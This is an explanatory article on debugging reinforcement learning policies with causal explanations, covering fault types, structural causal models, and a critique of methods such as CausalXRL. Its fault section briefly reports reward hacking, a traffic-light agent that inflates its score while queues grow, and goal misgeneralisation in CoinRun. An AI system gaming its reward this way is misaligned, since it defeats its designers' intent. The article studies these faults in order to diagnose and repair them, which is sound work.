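# Interactive causal explanations for debugging reinforcement learning policies

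## Reinforcement learning policies, their faults and what counts as a cause

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a building's cooling system. It receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation and is now usually a neural network. Nobody can read a network's weights like ordinary code, so when a policy misbehaves, the practitioner (the person who trains, tests or adjusts it) has to find the reason some other way. One approach is interactive causal explanation, in which software computes what made the policy act as it did, displays the result, and lets the practitioner ask a further question or change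 the policy.

### A policy in a small grid world

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a six-by-six grid as a test environment for EvalXRL, a benchmark they have designed but not yet run. Some squares hold a large treasure worth 10 points, some a small treasure worth 1, and some a pit that deducts 5.

The state is everything about the grid that affects what happens next, which here is the agent's square and the uncollected treasures. The actions are the four moves, and the reward is the number of points a move earns. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

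Training aims at the largest expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less. From step t onwards it is

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value. With γ = 0.3 it keeps less than a hundred-thousandth, and for practical purposes the agent has no reason to walk ten steps for anything. Both γ and the reward function come from a person, and training has no access to what that person meant by them.

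### Why a policy is harder to debug than a classifier

A classifier, such as a network that labels photographs, makes each prediction on its own. If it labels a cat as a dog, the practitioner has the photograph, the wrong answer and the right answer. A policy's mistakes unfold over time. The agent may fall into a pit at step twelve because it entered a row with pits on both sides at step five, and no step in the trajectory is labelled as the mistake. Deshpande and Schneider (2020), who describe an early visualisation prototype in *Vizarel*, add that reinforcement learning involves a stronger feedback loop between the researcher and the model, which is another reason why tools made for classifiers do not carry over. They think a tool should ideally help the researcher work out which sequence of events led to a behaviour and how to get the intended behaviour instead.

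A policy also determines the data it learns from. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) opens with a question on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow from a developer who had trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, but whose reward had stuck at a poor level. The code always took the action that the network rated highest and never tried a random one, so the agent never collected the experience that would have corrected the ratings. Inspecting the network would have revealed bad weights, but a few missing lines of code had caused them.

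The score itself can also look fine when something is wrong. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately corrupted observations, actions and rewards as they passed between the code that runs the environment and the code that trains the policy. In Pendulum, a task in which every reward is zero or negative, they set all rewards to zero. The training log then showed a return of 0, the best possible, while the resulting policies scored between −1196 and −1639 in a clean environment. When they corrupted at most a tenth of the values, a threshold on the learning curve detected no more than one run in ten in any of four environments. Chance variation explains much of this. One corrupted value moved the final return in Pendulum by a median of 15, while changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 11.

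Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks on the learning curve, 723 still ended with a policy that scored within the normal range or above it. That may not hold beyond simple simulated tasks with frequent rewards. Keeping a record on each side and comparing the two step by step did catch every fault wherever Gou and Lu tried it, and added about 3% to training time on Pendulum. A practitioner would do well to rule out such faults before asking why a policy behaves as it does.

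### Kinds of fault

Nikanjam and colleagues compiled the first catalogue of faults specific to these programs. In 761 forum posts and bug reports, they found 27 real faults of 11 types, including missing exploration (the pole-balancing case), failing to reset the environment, and updating the wrong network. Of the 19 developers and researchers they surveyed, 63% had encountered missing exploration and rated it both serious and hard to fix, the highest share for any type. The catalogue covers only coding errors. Three respondents mentioned the definition of the problem, including its reward function, but the researchers excluded these comments because they were not directly about faults in programs.

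That boundary has since moved. In the survey reported by *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (2023), developers most often named reward (86%), environment (83%) and hyperparameters (80%) as difficulties. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, examined 2,787 posts, focusing on people who use ready-made algorithms, and added a poorly designed reward function and a poorly chosen discount factor to the list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now lists the environment, the reward, the observations and the deployment pipeline among the places where a project may fail. As developers rely more on libraries for the algorithm, more of the faults lie in how they specify the task, and reading the code is less likely to reveal them. Five kinds of fault matter most for explanation.

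**Wrong reward.** A traffic-light controller rewarded for vehicles passing per second flips the signals back and forth, which inflates the count while the queues grow. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two forms of it by their remedy. The remedy is to revise the scoring rule if it is flawed, or to fix the simulator if the rule is reasonable but the agent exploits a glitch.

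If someone mistakenly sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99 on the treasure grid, the agent settles for small treasures nearby. Cutting the large treasure's reward from 10 to 1.5 can produce the same behaviour, so a developer can't distinguish the two faults just by watching the agent.

**Shifted environment.** A data centre's cooling agent learns in summer and goes to work in winter. No line of code is wrong.

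**Drifting sensor.** A thermometer in the same data centre starts to read 5 °C too high. The policy's actions would be sensible if the reading were correct.

A **misleading cue** is an input that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two networks learn to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. One sees the whole picture, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other sees the picture with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings closely, but only the network with the masked view drives well on the road. The other brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking. The paper reports the same effect in control tasks and Atari games, where policies given the previous action as an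 extra input needed many more demonstrations or failed outright.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that this evidence comes from simplified environments into which the experimenters had inserted the cue. The evidence is also limited to policies that learned by imitation. An agent that learns from reward acts during training, so it would lose reward immediately if it waited for the brake light before braking.

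In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent trained with a correct reward function can still learn to follow a misleading cue if the cue holds in every training run. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which only reaching a coin earns reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

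Langosco and colleagues add a distinction that gives practitioners a quick first test, which is to check how a misbehaving policy scores on its training reward. If the reward is wrong, the policy scores highly while doing something its designer did not want, whereas a policy with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly once the environment changes.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The brake light is also small enough to define the causal vocabulary exactly. Take three yes-or-no variables in each frame of the recording: a pedestrian is in the road (P), the driver brakes (B), the dashboard light is on (L). A structural causal model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes plus a noise term for everything left out. Here the graph is P → B → L. With invented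 numbers, and with all the chance events independent, the equations might be:

- P = 1 in 10% of frames.
- B = 1 if P = 1, or if the driver has some other reason to brake, which happens in 10% of frames.
- L = 1 if B = 1 and a loose contact in the bulb holds, which it does half the time.

An association is what one variable indicates about another in the recorded data. In this model the light comes on only when the driver is braking, so the probability of braking given that the light is on is 1. Training a network to copy the recordings therefore favors using the light as a sign of braking.

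An intervention, written do(L = 1), sets a variable from outside, as if a mechanic had wired the light to stay on. In the graph, this deletes the arrow into L and changes nothing else. The driver still brakes in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of frames, exactly as often as before, compared with 100% of the frames in which the light is merely observed to be on. This gap shows that the light is a sign of braking but doesn't cause it. The badly trained network is faulty because, unlike the driver, it brakes in response to the same intervention.

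A counterfactual concerns one particular case. Suppose that in a given frame there was a pedestrian, the driver braked and the light came on. Would the light have come on without the pedestrian? For frames in general, removing pedestrians leaves a 10% chance that the driver brakes for another reason and a 50% chance that the contact holds, so the light has a 5% chance of coming on. In this frame the contact evidently held, and with that fact fixed the chance is 10%. The calculation infers the noise terms from what happened, changes the one thing in question, then works the equations forward. A counterfactual needs more than an intervention does, because the whole model has to be right, including the noise.

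### Four things a causal explanation may describe

The question "Why did you take that action?" is ambiguous. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) note in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a user may be asking which combination of features led to the action, or why the agent passed over the alternatives. For debugging, it helps to separate four things the answer could be about. In the example of the cooling agent with the faulty thermometer, a practitioner who sees only that the electricity bill has gone up could be asking about any of them.

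An explanation may describe how the environment works. For example, weather and cooling power determine the temperature of the server racks, which determines the thermometer's reading. Practitioners can use such an explanation to check whether the environment works as they assume. The fault would appear here as a reading 5 °C above the true temperature, and the explanation need not include the policy.

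A causal explanation may describe what an action brings about. For example, we might ask whether the racks would have stayed within their limits if the agent had cooled less at two in the afternoon, and how much the cooling would have cost. The answer establishes whether the action was a mistake and which alternative was better, but not why the policy chose the action.

A third possible subject is the inputs the policy responds to. The practitioner changes one input, such as the thermometer reading, holds the others fixed and sees whether the action changes. This test is decisive for the brake light. For the cooling agent, it would show that the policy relies heavily on the thermometer. A healthy policy should too, so a practitioner who ran only this test might conclude that nothing was wrong.

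Lastly, an explanation may describe which units inside the network carry the reading through to the action, and what happens if someone alters their activity. This can help show where in the network a behaviour arises and whether it could be changed there. It won't locate a fault that lies outside the network, such as a bad thermometer.

These causal claims are about different variables, and good evidence for one does not support another. For example, an accurate graph of the data centre does not show that the policy uses the relationships in it. I think much of the confusion about "causal explanations" of policies comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

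### From symptom to repair

Debugging a policy is a loop in which the practitioner notices a symptom, forms a hypothesis about the fault, tests it, makes a repair, and runs the policy again to see whether it performs better. Diagnosis is the part that identifies the fault. Langosco and colleagues' work on CoinRun includes every step of this loop, although they did not set out to demonstrate it.

The agent ran past the coin, which might have been plain incompetence. To check for this, the researchers' formal definition compares how probable a trajectory is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary policies. If the first probability is higher and the reward is low, the policy counts as pursuing some other goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that headed for the wrong square, and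 0.07 to one that had only memorised a route. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent.

The agent's behaviour was consistent with heading right or with heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Some evidence for the wall came from the critic, a second network used in training to estimate how much return each state will bring. It gave its highest values to states at the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. An explanation based on the critic's values would therefore have misdescribed the policy.

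The repair was to place the coin at random in some training levels. Doing so in only 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour on levels with a randomly placed coin. The researchers also counted how often the agent died or got stuck, so the recheck covered skill as well as the goal. A diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose between the available repairs. Here the same repair would have suited either hypothesis, because random placement breaks the coin's link with both the right-hand side and the wall.

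### Who uses explanations

The usual evidence that engineers want such tools comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. According to the study, explanations mostly went to machine learning engineers debugging a model, and seldom to the people affected by its decisions. The most common technique scored how much each input feature mattered to a prediction, and no interviewee had deployed a technique that explains a model as a whole. The examples are predictive models for tasks such as loan repayment or smile detection, and the study offers no specific evidence about reinforcement learning.

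*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommenders, still cites earlier work for the claim that engineers use explanations mainly for debugging and model development. It also cites an older warning that data scientists over-trust and misuse explanation tools. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) found that software developers are a promising audience for explainability, but judged popular tools better for understanding a model in general than for finding possible faults.

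*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a survey of 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods. About 62% had intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, and 53% had debugging or model improvement among their goals. Three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good. The sample is small, seven in ten respondents worked in academia, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

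## Learning a causal graph from an agent's behaviour

The graph of the brake light, P → B → L, was easy to write down because we already know how brake lights work. For a trained agent, we have to find out which arrows exist and how strong they are, usually from recorded trajectories. Three methods published between 2019 and 2026 leave progressively less of the graph for experts to draw. They also differ in what an arrow means, so a practitioner who overlooks this can easily misread the graph.

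### A graph drawn by experts

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings and train armies to destroy each other. The agent has four actions, and nine variables describe the state. These include the numbers of workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B) and allied units (A_n), as well as two variables that represent the agent's goals, destroyed enemy units (D_u) and destroyed enemy buildings (D_b).

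An expert draws the arrows of the causal graph. Each arrow is labelled with an action, which distinguishes this "action influence model" from an ordinary structural causal model. Depots (S) and barracks (B) affect the number of allied units (A_n) only when the agent trains units, so the arrows S → A_n and B → A_n are labelled with the training action. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that can change it. Software records the state, action, reward and next state at every step, and a regression uses this data to update only the equations for the action taken. When the agent builds a depot, the regression adjusts only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

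To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the software starts from the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the goals, here S → A_n → D_u and D_b. If the chain is long, it reports only the two ends. To answer "Why not build barracks?", the software also follows the chain from barracks, B → A_n → D_u and D_b, and uses the equations to find the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In the published example, the agent has 12 workers, 2 barracks and 1 depot, and barracks would have been the better choice if it had 3 depots. The software puts only the difference between the two cases, 1 depot versus 3, into a template. The resulting answer is that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings.

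The software derives this answer from the graph, the equations and the current state, without using the policy network. If an agent built depots out of habit, the template would still give destroying the enemy as the reason, so the model needs to be checked against what the agent does. Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people and also used the equations to predict the agent's next action. They chose the action whose equation gave the largest difference between a variable's current and predicted values, assuming that the agent would try to follow the optimal policy. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In five standard benchmark tasks, the best accuracies ranged from 56.9% to 86.0%. The lowest was for a walking robot with continuous actions, which the model cannot handle accurately. The assumption that the agent is trying to act optimally is awkward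 for debugging, where that is in doubt.

Madumal and colleagues concede that needing the graph in advance is a weakness, though they think it is much easier to specify the direction of the arrows by hand than the equations. Their follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), keeps the same definition of the model.

### Finding the arrows by testing for independence

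Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the arrows from data. They divide each step into inputs, which are the current state variables and the action, and outputs, which are the next values of the state variables and any outcome such as a crash. Every arrow runs from an input to an output, so the direction is settled in advance. What remains is to decide which arrows exist, and for this they run a conditional independence test on every pair. The test asks whether one variable still helps to predict another given the values of all the rest:

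u_i → v_j exists if and only if u_i and v_j are dependent given all the other inputs.

The method has to account for the other inputs because the policy itself creates correlations. Suppose the data centre's cooling agent runs the fans harder whenever electricity is cheap. The racks will be cooler after those hours, and a method that tested only two variables at a time would draw an arrow from price to temperature. Once the fan speed is known, the price doesn't help predict the temperature any further, so a method that conditions on fan speed leaves that arrow out.

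Yu and colleagues prove that this rule recovers the true arrows if the outputs arise independently of each other given the inputs, and if every independence in the data reflects the graph rather than a coincidence. Under those conditions, the arrows also don't depend on which policy collected the data. The graph describes the environment, so a practitioner could keep it after retraining the agent.

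An action influence model cannot have a separate equation for every setting of a throttle. Yu and colleagues instead feed the action into a neural network, one for each output variable, which computes how much weight each state variable receives under that action:

α_i = exp(k_i · q(a)) / (1 + Σ_m exp(k_m · q(a)))

Here q(a) is a vector computed from the action a, k_i is a vector learned for state variable i, and the sum runs over the state variables with an arrow into the output. Variables whose weight exceeds a threshold count as causes under that action, so any throttle setting has a graph specific to it. To explain an action, the software simulates several steps ahead, with the policy choosing the later actions, and highlights every path that leads to a reward. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with two throttles, the chain ran from the throttles to the lander's velocities, and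 then to its angle and its distance from the target.

In an artificial environment with a known graph and deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered the dependencies with 99.3% accuracy when it used the independence tests, and 90.0% when it used only the network's weights. The weights alone were also misleading in a StarCraft II task in which the agent trains marines. Without the tests, the game clock came out as the main cause of the number of supply depots, with a weight of about 0.78, because the agent always builds more depots as time goes on.

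Even with the tests, the method missed some arrows. The graph for the marine task has no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploring too little in that direction. The missing arrow is a useful clue for practitioners, since too little exploration is a common fault. It may also have harmed the policy, which was trained in this task on steps simulated by the same model, where extra workers brought in no extra money.

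In Lunar Lander, the graph contained no cause for the lander coming to rest. Yu and colleagues say the policy gave too few opportunities to find one, and conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the policy. That conclusion does not follow, because having too little data to establish what makes the lander rest does not show how much resting matters to the policy.

### How CausalXRL builds a graph

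In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) stop tying arrows to actions. Their main environment is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which one agent commands many units at once, so no single action accounts for the changes from one step to the next. They also argue that arrows tied to actions are uninformative in such games. Attacking units damage the enemy's base because they can attack, so a viewer learns little more from an arrow showing this than from watching the game.

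Experts first choose the features. The raw state of a MicroRTS game is a 16 × 16 grid with 27 numbers per square, or 6,912 in total. The experts replace it with counts of each type of unit on each side, such as the agent's Barracks (blue) and the opponent's Heavies (red), which are strong fighting units. For harder cases, Zhang and colleagues propose that experts suggest features separately, argue over disputed ones while looking at the same replay, and then vote, with votes weighted by confidence.

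The software replays episodes of the trained agent and stores the features whenever at least one of them changes. It computes the change in each feature from one stored step to the next, Δκ_i = κ_i(t+1) − κ_i(t). It also rescales the numerical features so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

For every ordered pair of features, with j as the possible cause and i as the possible effect, it then fits a model that predicts the change in i from the current values of j and of every other feature except i:

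Δκ_i = f(κ_j, κ_rest) + noise

The model is a set of Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART. A regression tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs ("more than two Barracks?") and outputs a number. BART adds up the outputs of many small trees, 200 by default in the original paper, *BART* (2008). It also draws many plausible sets of trees, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. The usual number of sets is about a thousand, according to *Very Fast Bayesian Additive Regression Trees on GPU* (Petrillo, 2024).

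With the fitted model, the software can estimate what difference feature j makes when the other features have the values x:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Y(1) is the change in feature i if feature j has the value 1, and Y(0) is the change if it has the value 0. At most one of the two happens in a given game, so the model has to estimate the other. Statisticians call the expected difference the conditional average treatment effect. Because of the rescaling, the default is to compare an average amount of j with one standard deviation more.

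Finally, the software collects many samples of the effect and keeps the arrow j → i only if the 2.5th percentile is above zero or the 97.5th percentile is below it. For example, it keeps the arrow if the middle 95% of the samples run from 0.1 to 0.6, but removes it if they run from −0.1 to 0.6. This rule may miss an influence that is positive in some situations and negative in others, so Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar situations and looking for a consistent effect within each group.

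They describe the rule as conservative, and their sensitivity test supports this. Widening the required interval from 90% to 95% removed five arrows from a MicroRTS graph, including blue Base → blue Worker and red Barracks → red Heavy. Both arrows represent real influences, since bases produce Workers and barracks produce Heavies in the game. The first probably disappeared because the agent nearly always has a base, which leaves few steps without one for comparison. A missing arrow therefore does not necessarily mean that there is no influence.

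### The global graph and the local models

The global graph summarises all the recorded episodes and shows only which arrows exist. A local model describes a single moment. To build it, the software reuses the trees it has already fitted, recomputes every effect for the feature values at that moment, and labels each remaining arrow with its average effect. Arrows may therefore appear, vanish or change strength from one moment to the next. An interactive display shows the local model beside the game board.

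In the published example, blue has many Workers and is building a Barracks, while red is already producing a Heavy. The local model has a positive arrow from blue Barracks to blue Ranged units, which attack from a distance, and a negative arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavies. Zhang and colleagues read this chain as a strategy for holding red back. A few steps later, a Ranged unit from the new Barracks destroyed a red Heavy. The researchers also simulated producing more blue Heavies instead, and one of those destroyed a red Heavy too, consistent with the model. These two episodes illustrate the reading but don't measure how often such predictions come true.

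The same local model has negative arrows in both directions between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units. Such a loop is allowed because each arrow links the current amount of one thing to the later change in another. Zhang and colleagues interpret the loop as a trade-off in what the agent produces. In the global graph, both arrows disappear when the interval widens to 99%.

Local models also require many tests. With 14 features there are 14 × 13 = 182 possible arrows. Even if no feature affected any other, testing each arrow with a 95% interval would produce about nine false arrows at the nominal error rate. The true number may be higher, because Petrillo warns that the BART sampler does not converge in most problems. He cites a case in which intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 54% of the time.

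### Does the graph predict what the agent does?

Zhang and colleagues ran trained agents for 200 episodes in each of four environments and compared the local model's predicted action with the one the agent took. The local model used BART to make a prediction for each feature with an arrow into the action, then weighted each prediction by the strength of its arrow. The two baselines, a linear model and a decision tree, predicted the action directly from the state. In the same experiments, the researchers compared the time taken to build the global graph with that of two established algorithms, PC and FCI.

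| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | accuracy | accuracy | accuracy | time | time | time |
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

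CausalXRL does worse than a plain decision tree on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, but better in the three larger environments, by 5.7 percentage points on MicroRTS-Lite. It is doubtful how much of this advantage comes from the causal graph, because CausalXRL uses BART, which combines many trees, and combined trees usually predict better than a single one. Zhang and colleagues did not include the fairer comparison with a BART model that predicts the action from the whole state without a graph.

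They also kept only those test cases in which the local model had at least one arrow into the action. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the states in which the graph does not explain what the agent did, and the paper does not report how many there were. The features in this experiment were the original state variables and the actions. The strategic graphs of MicroRTS contain only unit counts and have no node for an action, so the 86.0% does not apply to them.

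Good prediction also does not show that the arrows are causal, since the brake-light network matched its recordings closely too. Yu and colleagues scored their arrows against a known graph. The evaluation of CausalXRL includes no such check, although the rules of CartPole and MicroRTS determine many of the correct arrows.

### What the timing includes

PC starts with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection whenever it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables. It then determines the direction of as many of the remaining connections as it can. If one variable has k neighbours, the number of tests can grow like n^(k+2) for n variables. Zhang and colleagues give this as the complexity of methods based on independence tests, compared with n² for their own method.

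That criticism applies to PC but not to the procedure that Yu and colleagues use, which runs one test per pair. They give its total computational complexity as n³N log N, where N is the number of recorded steps. The n² for CausalXRL is the number of BART models to fit and excludes the time needed to fit each one. *An Infinite BART model* (2025) reports that BART with 200 trees on a single processor core took 5 to 6 seconds per 100 iterations for 100 observations, and 33 to 34 seconds for 10,000. The number of input variables made almost no difference to these times, so n² is a reasonable guide to how total fitting time grows as experts add features, but not to how long fitting takes in the first place.

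The reported half-second is hard to reconcile with these figures. The published algorithm fits the models inside the loop that builds the graph, and Zhang and colleagues describe the half-second as the training time needed to construct the graph. Half a second for 182 models is less than 3 milliseconds each. Petrillo's rule of thumb is 2,000 iterations per model, which would take at least 100 seconds per model at the speeds above. Even software a hundred times faster would need about three minutes for the whole graph. Either the models were far smaller than usual or the timing leaves out most of the fitting. The paper doesn't give the BART settings or the hardware, but the code is public, so anyone could check.

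The comparison is also odd because FCI took less than half as long as PC in every environment, even though it begins by pruning connections in the same way and then does more work. This suggests that the implementations or their settings differed. The algorithms also solve different problems. According to the tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, PC assumes that there are no loops and no hidden common causes. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* explains that FCI allows hidden common causes and sometimes detects them. CausalXRL allows loops but assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which may be part of why it is faster than FCI.

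### Hidden common causes

The formula f(1, x) − f(0, x) gives a causal effect only if x includes everything that influences both features. Zhang and colleagues assume it does, reasoning that the features include all relevant state variables. The raw state in MicroRTS does contain everything, but the unit counts omit positions, health and current orders. Suppose an enemy force approaches the agent's base, the agent trains Ranged units in response, and the attackers kill some Workers. A model with only counts as input may estimate that Ranged units reduce the number of Workers.

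Zhang and colleagues account for one such cause, elapsed game time, by adding it to the inputs. Otherwise, their method might link things that merely tend to occur at the same stage of a game, as the network of Yu and colleagues did.

The model for a change in feature i excludes the current value of i by design, which leaves out another possible common cause. Take the arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavies. Red can lose Heavies only if it has some, and a competent agent may build Ranged units when red has many. Red's losses of Heavies would then rise with the number of blue Ranged units, even if other units did all the killing. The negative arrow may well be correct, since Ranged units do attack, but its strength could be misleading.

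Storing a step only when something changed can also distort the graph. Suppose a count A changes in 10% of steps if there is a Barracks and never otherwise, while a count B changes independently in 10% of steps whether or not there is a Barracks. Without a Barracks, B changed in every stored step. With a Barracks, B changed in only 0.10/0.19, or about 53%, of the stored steps. The Barracks would seem to make B change less often, although it has no effect on B. In CartPole, where the position and speed change almost continuously, the rule discards few steps, so the problem hardly arises.

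One way to weaken such false links is to vary the agent's actions at random. Random changes share no common cause with the reward, so any difference in reward associated with them is their effect. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) perturb the actions while the policy runs and learn a simplified causal model of how the perturbations affect the total reward. They tried this on pendulum control and robot table tennis.

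### Features and unvisited states

Experts choose the features before anyone knows what the fault is. For the cooling agent with the faulty thermometer, they would probably include the thermometer reading. If the reading was 5 °C too high throughout the recording, subtracting the average would remove the error, and the changes from step to step would not contain it, so the graph could look normal. An expert who suspected the thermometer could add a second thermometer's reading as a feature, but would already have done most of the diagnosis.

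The recordings also cover only the states that the policy visits. Suppose the agent always has a Barracks by the middle of the game. The recordings then contain no late game without one, but the software can still compute f(0, x) for that case because a regression tree assigns every input to a leaf and returns the number stored there. The practitioner sees a weighted arrow, with no sign that half of the comparison has no matching data. This matters for debugging because a policy often fails in situations it rarely encountered.

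### A surrogate for the policy's behaviour

The arrow from blue Barracks to blue Lights, another type of fighting unit, depends both on the rules, which allow barracks to produce Lights, and on the policy, under which the agent chooses to produce them. Retraining the agent to prefer Ranged units could remove the arrow without any change in the game. Arrows between red features depend in the same way on the opponent, which in these experiments was the program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition.

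The graph of Yu and colleagues includes the action as an input, so its arrows describe an action's effects regardless of what chose it. Such a graph remains valid when the policy is retrained, but not when the environment changes. Either change can make a CausalXRL graph obsolete, and the practitioner has to record new episodes and refit the models after each attempted repair. Zhang and colleagues hope to let experts edit the graph and simulate the resulting changes to the policy. Any such tool would have the same problem, because the graph would no longer describe the edited policy.

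*CausalXRL* describes its graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour. They are meant to match what the policy did over the recorded trajectories, not to recover its internal reasoning or the computations in its network. The paper's lay summary makes the stronger claim that the graphs reveal the reasons behind specific decisions. This difference matters when two policies behave alike for different reasons. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent pursuing the coin and one merely running to the right could have produced the same trajectories and therefore the same graph, with the distance to the coin and the distance to the end of the level as interchangeable causes. Recording more games on those levels would not distinguish the two agents, so someone would have to move the coin to tell them apart.

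## Changing a state or an action and rerunning the policy

Moving the coin is an experiment on the policy, and practitioners can run such experiments in three direct ways. They can change the state and see whether the policy chooses a different action. They can force a different action, let the policy continue from there, and compare the outcomes. They can also replay a past episode with one thing changed, while keeping every chance event, such as a gust of wind, the same.

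Editing the state shows which inputs the policy responds to and requires only the trained network. Forcing an action shows what that action leads to, and also requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. A replay must also reproduce the original chance events. Strictly speaking, only a replay provides a counterfactual, but research papers use the word for any edited state or alternative action. This loose usage does little harm for edited states, because a network that always picks its highest-rated action involves no chance, but it can mislead for forced actions, whose outcomes may depend on chance.

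### Moving a treasure

Suppose an episode on the treasure grid ends as soon as the agent reaches a treasure. A small treasure worth 1 is two steps away, and a large one worth 10 is k steps away. A reward on step k is multiplied by γ^(k−1). At γ = 0.99, a healthy agent therefore values the large treasure at 9.80 if it is three steps away and 9.70 if it is four, and it takes the large treasure in both cases.

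An agent with a discount factor of 0.3 may settle for the small treasure. An agent trained with reward clipping, a widely used technique that caps every reward during training, may do the same, because with a cap of 1 the large treasure earns no more reward than the small one. Both are among the faults that Rachum and colleagues propose for this grid.

| Agent | Small treasure, 2 steps away | Large treasure, 3 steps away | Large treasure, 4 steps away |
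|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (γ = 0.99) | 0.99 | 9.80 | 9.70 |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Rewards clipped to 1 (γ = 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

When the large treasure is four steps away, both faulty agents take the small one, so the practitioner can't tell which setting to repair by watching them. Moving the large treasure one step closer distinguishes the two faults. The agent with the low discount factor now goes for the large treasure, whose discounted value is 0.9 compared with 0.3 for the small one, but the agent with clipped rewards still prefers the small one.

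Testing more distances lets the user estimate the discount factor. If the rewards are right, an agent prefers a large treasure k steps away when 10γ^(k−1) is greater than γ. An agent that takes it at three steps but not at four must have a discount factor between 0.1 and about 0.32.

This reasoning assumes that training found the best policy for the faulty settings. At four steps, 0.3 and 0.27 are close enough that a real network could learn to prefer either option, so trying several layouts would be sensible. The result also depends on the rules of the episode. Cutting the large treasure's reward to 1.5 can have the same effect on the original grid but would not here, because the treasure would still be worth 1.46 at four steps.

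### What a saliency map leaves open

On a small grid, it is obvious what to move. In a video game with thousands of pixels, practitioners often start with a saliency map, which colours the parts of the input that most affected a decision. Greydanus and colleagues' 2018 method for Atari games blurs one small patch of the screen at a time and records how much the network's output changes. Each blur is a small state test, but the viewer has to work out how the coloured patches explain the agent's behaviour.

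If a saliency map for the CoinRun agent highlighted the right-hand end of the level, it would show only that blurring that area changes the agent's output. The coin and the wall are both there, and the map wouldn't show which one matters or what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else. A viewer could still easily conclude that the agent was going for the coin.

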